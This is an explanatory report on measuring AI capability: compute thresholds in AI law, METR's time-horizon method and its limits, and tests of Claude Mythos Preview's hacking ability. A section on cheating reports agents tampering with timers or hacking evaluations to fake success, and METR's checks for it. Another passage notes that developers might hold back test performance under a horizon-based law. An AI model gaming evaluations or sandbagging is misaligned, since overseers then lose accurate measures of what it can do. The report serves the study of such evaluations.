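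The price of using AI has fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that reached each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

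This figure is easy to misuse in arguments about training thresholds because it measures the cost of running a model. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins lower that cost without changing how much compute training requires. Prices also fall at very different rates. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that they fall by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score and by 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Companies may also train models specifically to do well on the tests.

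Still, the trend matters for the law because part of the saving comes from smaller models, which usually take less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. A model with 30 billion parameters, about the most such a card can handle, would need more than 55 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^25 FLOP. A model small enough for a home computer can therefore have abilities that were at the frontier a year earlier, even though its training compute is far below the threshold.

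Distillation makes this easier. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 to generate a trillion tokens of training material for a "student" model with 8 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the student on a total of 15 trillion tokens, including this material and other text, adds about 7 × 10^23. The total is 1.5 × 10^24, less than a sixth of the threshold, although the student has learned from a model that took 3.8 × 10^25 to train. Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate synthetic data but doesn't mention the compute used to train the model that generates it. The Commission's guidelines treat a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as general-purpose, so its developer has documentation and copyright duties but doesn't have to do the testing required for systemic-risk models.

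Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because it can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. The model attempts many exercises, and the developer strengthens whatever led to right answers. DeepSeek used only about 5% more chip time to turn V3 into a reasoning model, R1, and the score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics exam, rose from 39% to 80%. European law counts this stage of training, but adding 5% to the total hardly ever moves a model across a threshold. Where developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning, the total rises further, but 6ND no longer gives the right figure, because the model generates many attempts and may learn from only some of them. This makes the total even harder for outsiders to estimate.

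Some of R1's improvement came from letting the model reason at length before it answered. The thresholds leave out this compute, which is used each time someone runs the model. A user with enough money can let a model reason for longer, run it a hundred times and keep the best answer, or set many copies to work together. More than 700 agents, all running on two OpenAI models, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The models' training compute would be the same whether they ran one agent or 700. As running a model gets cheaper, more people will be able to afford to use models in these ways.

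Lawmakers cannot simply convert the compute spent using a model into an equivalent amount of training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that the exchange rate may differ from task to task. Having a model make a hundred attempts helps a great deal when the user can check the answers, as with a computer program that either works or doesn't, but much less when the user needs a plan that can be tried only once.

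### The dispute over thresholds

By mid-2024 both the American order and the European Act relied on compute, and researchers disagreed about whether they should. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended the thresholds as an initial filter. They argued that compute rises with capability and cost, that developers know it before training, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can help verify it. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, which can't afford such training runs. But they did not think compute showed how dangerous a model was. They proposed that models crossing the threshold be examined more closely, and that the safeguards required depend on the results.

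Several other measures could replace training compute. Estimates of risk would be closest to what regulators care about, but nobody could make them reliably. Tests of ability are more direct than compute, but they require a trained model, and by then the developer has spent most of the money. "Effective compute" adjusts the count for better algorithms, so a training run that is twice as efficient counts double. To use it, regulators would need to know how efficient each company's methods are, and companies guard this information closely.

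Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker wrote that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for a fixed number, and that the existing thresholds would probably fail. One example was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023. Much smaller models, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, outperformed it within a year. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the small Llama about 7 × 10^23, so the better model used less than a fifth of the compute. If governments insisted on thresholds, Hooker wanted them to adjust the thresholds as the field changed and to combine compute with other signs of risk.

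Neither side thought that compute measured danger. They differed over how much harm it does to use a filter that misses some models. Heim and Koessler's case depends on a better assessment after the filter. This works well for the models the filter catches, but under a strict threshold nobody has to examine the ones it misses. Hooker's evidence is strong on this point but weaker as an argument against using compute to find the leading companies. Those companies have continued to train very large models even as their methods improved, because they use the compute they save to build better models.

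A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. They found that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. An office with 40 safety staff could plausibly examine 16 models a year, but not 100.

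In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that spend the most on AI research and development, instead of sorting models at all. This would cover a company's security and its use of unreleased models, which matter more after the break-ins of 2026. Companies would also find it harder to avoid the rules by splitting up a training run or distilling a model. The revenue tests in California and New York partly take this approach, but they could miss a new company with a very powerful model and few customers.

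The White House order of June 2026 already uses hacking ability as its trigger. Researchers have also developed more general measures of what AI agents can do, such as the length of the tasks they complete. These measures are closer to what worries governments than training compute is, but someone still has to decide which of the thousands of new models to test, and compute is an easy way to draw up that list.

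The EU could keep a compute threshold but change the number, as the Act allows the Commission to do. It would first have to decide what the threshold is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise as those models grow. But a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because a better model exists, and building such a model takes less compute each year. To cover these models, the threshold would have to fall until it applied to hundreds of developers. Compute is much better suited to identifying the most advanced models. The AI Office can use it to see where new abilities are likely to appear first, but once an ability is known and spreading to small models, the office will have to test for it directly.

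## METR's time horizon as a measure of what AI agents can do

Benchmarks that test AI abilities directly soon become saturated, meaning that the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Researchers can no longer use a saturated benchmark to tell which of two models is better or how quickly models are improving. They then write a harder one, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how this left researchers with many short trend lines instead of a single long one.

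In March 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed a common scale for AI agents based on the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and an agent's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

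### From tasks to a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another takes a person 56 minutes and involves writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software marks all the results.

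METR then timed people on the same tasks. Most were outside professionals with about five years' experience on average. They had the same tools as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for working fast. METR's own employees did the shortest tasks. The study drew on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, METR used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less distorted by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

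Next, each agent attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every run as a success or a failure. Some tasks have a graded score, such as how much faster a program runs. METR sets the pass mark for these tasks at roughly human level, so an agent that gets most of the way to that mark still fails.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

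P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The horizon, h, and the steepness of the curve, β, are the values that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is 50%. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of task length has the same effect on the formula, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four.

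Suppose an agent has a horizon of 240 minutes and a β of 0.7. An eight-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, and the formula gives the agent a 33% chance of completing it. To find the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, set P to 0.8. The part of the formula inside the exponential, β(log₂ h − log₂ t), must then equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task has to be almost two doublings shorter than four hours:

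240/2^1.98 ≈ 61 minutes

An agent with a four-hour horizon therefore fails one in five tasks that would take a person an hour. On the same curve, it reaches 95% reliability only on tasks of about 13 minutes. If a company gave it ten one-hour jobs and its failures were independent, it would get all ten right only about 11% of the time.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that a graph based on it does not address reliability at all. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, because estimating those would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could change the result. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that human reliability also tends to fall on longer tasks, so requiring the same success rate at every task length may be an unfair test of whether AI has matched people.

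The success rate that matters depends on how bad a failure would be. A hospital that lets an agent change prescriptions needs a rate far above 80%, whereas a criminal who can try a hundred targets may need only 10%. Trying again doesn't always help, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

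### The estimates so far

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 212 days, with a 95% range of 171 to 249 days. If the trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026. It increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and removed or repaired some tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days (107 to 161) on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. METR believes the new tasks are a better set but differ slightly in difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of test.

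The table gives METR's January estimates and, in the last row, its later one for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November version) | 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
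| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, and its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

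Forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, agents would reach the one-month horizon around June 2027. At the original rate of one doubling every 212 days, they would reach it in April 2028.

The trend is more robust than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction if METR's timed workers were consistently slow or fast. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful attempts suggest. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, since it would then have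 underestimated how long those tasks normally take. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questioned the scale itself. Using results from 26 AI systems, it found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take about two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. An agent therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid rise in time horizons between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

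### When models complete nearly every task

METR estimates a time horizon by finding the task lengths at which an agent starts to fail. If an agent passes every task, there is no such point, so a curve with a horizon of 200 hours fits the results at least as well as one with a horizon of 20 hours. METR can then say only that the true horizon is above some minimum.

Opus 4.6 was already close to this. METR calculates its ranges by redrawing the set of tasks at random thousands of times and fitting a new curve each time. When a draw leaves out most of the few long tasks that the agent failed, the estimated horizon rises sharply, which is why the top of the range for Opus 4.6 is more than five times the estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally and put more weight on the raw results. Of 19 software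 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

The choice of curve also matters more as failures become rare, because a few mistakes on easy tasks can greatly flatten the usual logistic curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double the 80% horizons. A 35% reduction could bring a 50% horizon of 12 hours below eight hours.

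More short tasks wouldn't help. Opus 4.6 passed 94% of the tasks between 16 minutes and about an hour, so its 98% pass rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes adds almost no information. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* made this point and argued that METR could easily fix the problem by paying for more long tasks. A reader replied in a comment that even the existing, incomplete set of human times had taken several researcher-years to collect.

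If METR had three people attempt each of 30 tasks that take one working month, it would need about 15,000 hours of human work, six times the total in the original study. Many attempts would also be wasted, since only 286 of the original 558 attempts at tasks longer than the 30-second ones succeeded. METR measured human times for just five of the 31 long tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. It was already building longer tasks in November 2025, but by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the enlarged set was nearly saturated.

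METR released an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title includes the claim that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

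Some very long tasks are easy to mark. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Evaluators can then compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. Agents can now complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. But this method needs a finished program to compare against, so it can't test whether an agent would choose a worthwhile program to write.

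METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent deliver the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend very roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported in July that six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The test has no maximum score, because there is always more speed to gain. But the result depends heavily on one contest and on a rough estimate of what its volunteers' time is worth.

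### Tidy tasks and real work

Real jobs are less orderly than METR's tasks. A programmer may have to find out what a customer wants, agree on a plan with colleagues and avoid mistakes that can't be undone. Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks were so contrived, and the people METR timed so few and unrepresentative, that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace workers.

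METR had raised much of this itself. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was new to everyone or used up a limited resource. The average was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. However, success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. This suggests that agents reach a given success rate later on messier tasks but don't improve more slowly, at least within the narrow range tested.

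Automatic marking can also make agents look more useful than they are. In one study, METR found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. A change can pass every test and still be badly written or break something that the tests don't cover.

METR also advises treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, because people who know a project well are much faster. On a small set of problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and found similar exponential growth, but in some fields the horizon was still only seconds or minutes.

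Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added new evidence in November 2026 from records of how AI performs on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Forecasts based on benchmark scores and METR's scale gave lengths 41 and 33 times greater.

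Much of this gap may arise because experts work faster than newcomers. If the companies' employees are ten times faster at their own work than METR's contractors would be, a gap of about three- to fourfold remains, and messier work could plausibly account for that. But neither explanation would change the doubling time, so they don't account for Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. The slower growth is the more serious objection, although the evidence covers only a few months at one company. Employees may also have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

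METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but METR rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train models for this sort of work because no program can instantly distinguish good research ideas from bad ones. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

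### Successes obtained by cheating

An agent can also pass a task without doing it. If METR asks for a faster program, for example, the agent might tamper with the timer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report, a study of unreleased models at four companies. In that study, agents hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way in some apparently successful runs on tasks that take people many hours.

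A modest amount of cheating can considerably distort a horizon estimate. Suppose an agent appears to pass 70% of its runs at a certain task length, but a fifth of those passes were cheats. Counting those passes as failures lowers the pass rate to 56%. With the β of 0.7 used earlier, this correction would cut the estimated horizon by almost half.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs in which an agent may have cheated. Several people review these runs and change the scores where necessary. This checking, broken software and faulty tasks are some of the reasons an evaluation that should take about a day usually takes at least one or two weeks. Reviewers can still miss a subtle trick, particularly in a long run with thousands of lines to read. METR also checks whether each agent had a large enough computing budget, because an agent that runs out partway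 through will look less able than it is.

### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. The index therefore covers some of the work that METR's tasks leave out, including work that software can't grade.

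When the index appeared, the best agent scored only 2.5%. GPT-5 was one of the leading models then, and METR later estimated its horizon at about three and a half hours. On the curve used earlier, the success rate of a model with that horizon would fall to 2.5% only on tasks of about 134 hours, or more than three working weeks. Most of the projects were much shorter, so their length can't explain the low score. The agents were much worse at this kind of work than at METR's software tasks.

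By November 2026 Anthropic had reported scores on the index of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is evidence that AI is improving on more than tidy, automatically marked tasks. It also shows that one measure can lag far behind another. Someone who looked only at METR's graph in October 2025 might have expected agents to replace many freelancers already, but the index alone would have made them look nearly useless.

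The index is easier to interpret than a time horizon because a client can see what share of projects the agent did well enough. But a percentage can't rise above 100, so the index will saturate too. It also doesn't distinguish between an agent that nearly finished a project and one that made no progress.

### How companies and governments use the figure

OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest horizon, and investors study METR's graph for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Forecasters also rely on the graph, and the group behind *AI 2027* called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR takes no money from the major AI companies, but they give it free computing credits.

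Companies also have a safety reason to care about the time horizon, since an agent that can work through long tasks alone could do more damage if it misbehaved. METR prioritizes evaluations that help people assess this kind of risk. It does not promise to test every important model, and in mid-2026 its page still lacked estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Governments have used time horizons mainly to follow trends. The British AI Security Institute, for example, has charted the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. None of the laws and orders described so far uses a time horizon to trigger its requirements.

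A legal threshold would be hard to apply while the estimates are so uncertain. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above eight hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was under five and a half hours, but the range was from less than three to more than 12, so a regulator couldn't be confident whether the model was above the threshold. The law would also give developers a reason to hold back a model's performance in the test, whereas at present they want a high score. A regulator could more safely use a long horizon as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler would use compute.

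## From test scores to risk: the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers got similar tools. Several groups have since tested the model's hacking ability, and its scores can now be compared with some evidence about real attacks.

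Hacking often requires both finding a vulnerability, which is a weakness in software, and developing an exploit, which uses that weakness to do something the software's makers meant to prevent. The evidence that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models is much stronger for developing exploits than for finding vulnerabilities.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

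Anthropic also compared how often Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which puts the number of attempts at 250, adds that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The result shows that the model could reliably pick out a promising flaw and exploit it, not that it could attack a browser in 181 different ways. Mythos Preview still beat the older model after the testers removed those two flaws. The test left out some Firefox defences that a real attacker would have to get past.

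Outsiders could check few of the thousands of other findings, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic hired security experts to review 198 of the reports, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. For some unpublished findings, the company released a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that anyone can check against the report once it is published. A match proves that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw is serious.

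Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit more at first if companies released such models carelessly.

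Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction. The company made a judgment based largely on what the model had done to real software. Benchmark scores did not settle the matter, since Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a standard hacking benchmark, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public test of exploit development was hard enough to measure it. Anthropic's judgment may have been sensible, but it gives outsiders no threshold to apply to the next model.

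### What the AI Security Institute found

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model has to break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

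These challenges test skills separately, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

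AISI made this network easier to attack than many real ones. The model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in that network's ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

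A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). A regulator relying on the first result would have had an outdated picture of Mythos Preview within weeks. AISI also tried to estimate the model's time horizon for hacking tasks, but had the same problem as METR because the model completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

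AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it in every completed run. AISI tested them with safeguards disabled. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that this did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or avoid a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the test could make some attacks look harder than they are.

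### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and had been released without a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated the two hacking skills separately.

For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single scale, a little like comparing pupils who sat different exams after allowing for how hard each exam was. It then plotted the models' scores against their release dates and drew a trend line from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, meaning that at the earlier pace, models would have reached its score about seven months later. The 90% range was three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five.

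The review also explained why the two models had looked so similar. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and some had used benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated. Two newer benchmarks separated Mythos Preview from other models more clearly:

- ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 with 21 of them. No other model did so with any when run with the same software and instructions.
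- ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in a wider range of programs. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them within the two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, although academics led the design of both and the ExploitBench team checked the results. Epoch AI also had to decide what counted as a perfect score on ExploitGym, because some of the flaws cannot give an attacker control. It set the maximum at 65% and found that any figure above 50% led to similar results. The estimated seven-month lead therefore has a wide margin of error, but there is good evidence of a real jump.

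Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search for flaws. An organisation that searched four times as much of its code might have found just as many extra flaws with an older model.

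Some evidence suggested that older models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a startup, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

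One of Anthropic's own tests is a fairer comparison because each model got the same number of tries. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the crashes by severity. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6. This suggests some improvement in finding flaws, though many crashes are not useful to an attacker and the cost of a run may differ between models.

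Epoch AI thought the practical advantage came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered. This could still make a big difference. If a team can check 100 reports a week, cutting the false alarms among them from 80 to 20 would raise the number of flaws it can confirm from 20 to 80, even if the model were no better at spotting flaws.

### Attacks and fixes since April

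In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software designed to test an organisation's defences, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. They exploited familiar weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, these weaknesses were neither new software flaws nor known ones that organisations had failed to patch.

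Anthropic's April tests did not measure this danger. They showed that a leading model could do difficult work that few people can do, whereas the autumn attackers mainly did easy work faster and more cheaply. A tester hoping to predict the autumn attacks would have learned more by measuring how much it costs to use a much weaker model to try simple attacks on thousands of organisations.

The US national database added 45,207 software flaws between January and 27 July 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of the year, while the number that attackers exploited rose by only 10%. The exploited share was 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000 and the share was still near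 1.4%, according to Clubic. Even when the share is steady, the number of exploited flaws grows in proportion to the total.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws (Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%. The 1.3% figure may also rise, because half of exploited flaws reach VulnCheck's list more than 80 days after publication, and many of the AI-discovered flaws were probably newer than that.

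Google's figures look worse. It counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Google suggested that most of the growth came from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already had a fix (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, 2026).

Defenders have fixed flaws much more slowly than AI has found them. Anthropic reported in May that Claude had identified 23,019 potential problems. In July VulnCheck found that only 126 had entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws, and that attackers had exploited one of those. In November Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Maintainers had therefore fixed about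 4% of the total. Some of the delay is deliberate, because Anthropic has people check the most serious findings first to avoid swamping maintainers with reports.

None of these figures isolates the effect of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to it, so the autumn attacks are weak evidence of what criminals would have done with it. GPT-5.5 and free hacking tools appeared in the same year and could have contributed to the rise in attacks. Defenders used the new models too, and the figures leave out attacks they prevented by fixing flaws in time. The number of recorded flaws also rises when people search harder. Comparing Glasswing's members with other organisations would not help either, because Anthropic chose members whose software is especially important and therefore an attractive target.

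### What a risk estimate needs beyond a score

To estimate harm from the April scores, an official would have to know who could use the model. At first, about 50 organisations could. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer of the usual blocks. Each of these decisions can change the risk even if the model's score stays the same. The official would also have to count people who buy access from illegal resellers, and users of rival models. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to 12 months.

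The official would then need to know what attackers lacked before. An intelligence agency that already employs expert hackers gains less from the model than a criminal who could never write an exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This suggests that the model can supply missing expertise. Money may not be a major obstacle either, since a thousand runs searching OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. But a gang that can already get into enough companies by guessing passwords has little use for sophisticated exploits until those companies improve their passwords.

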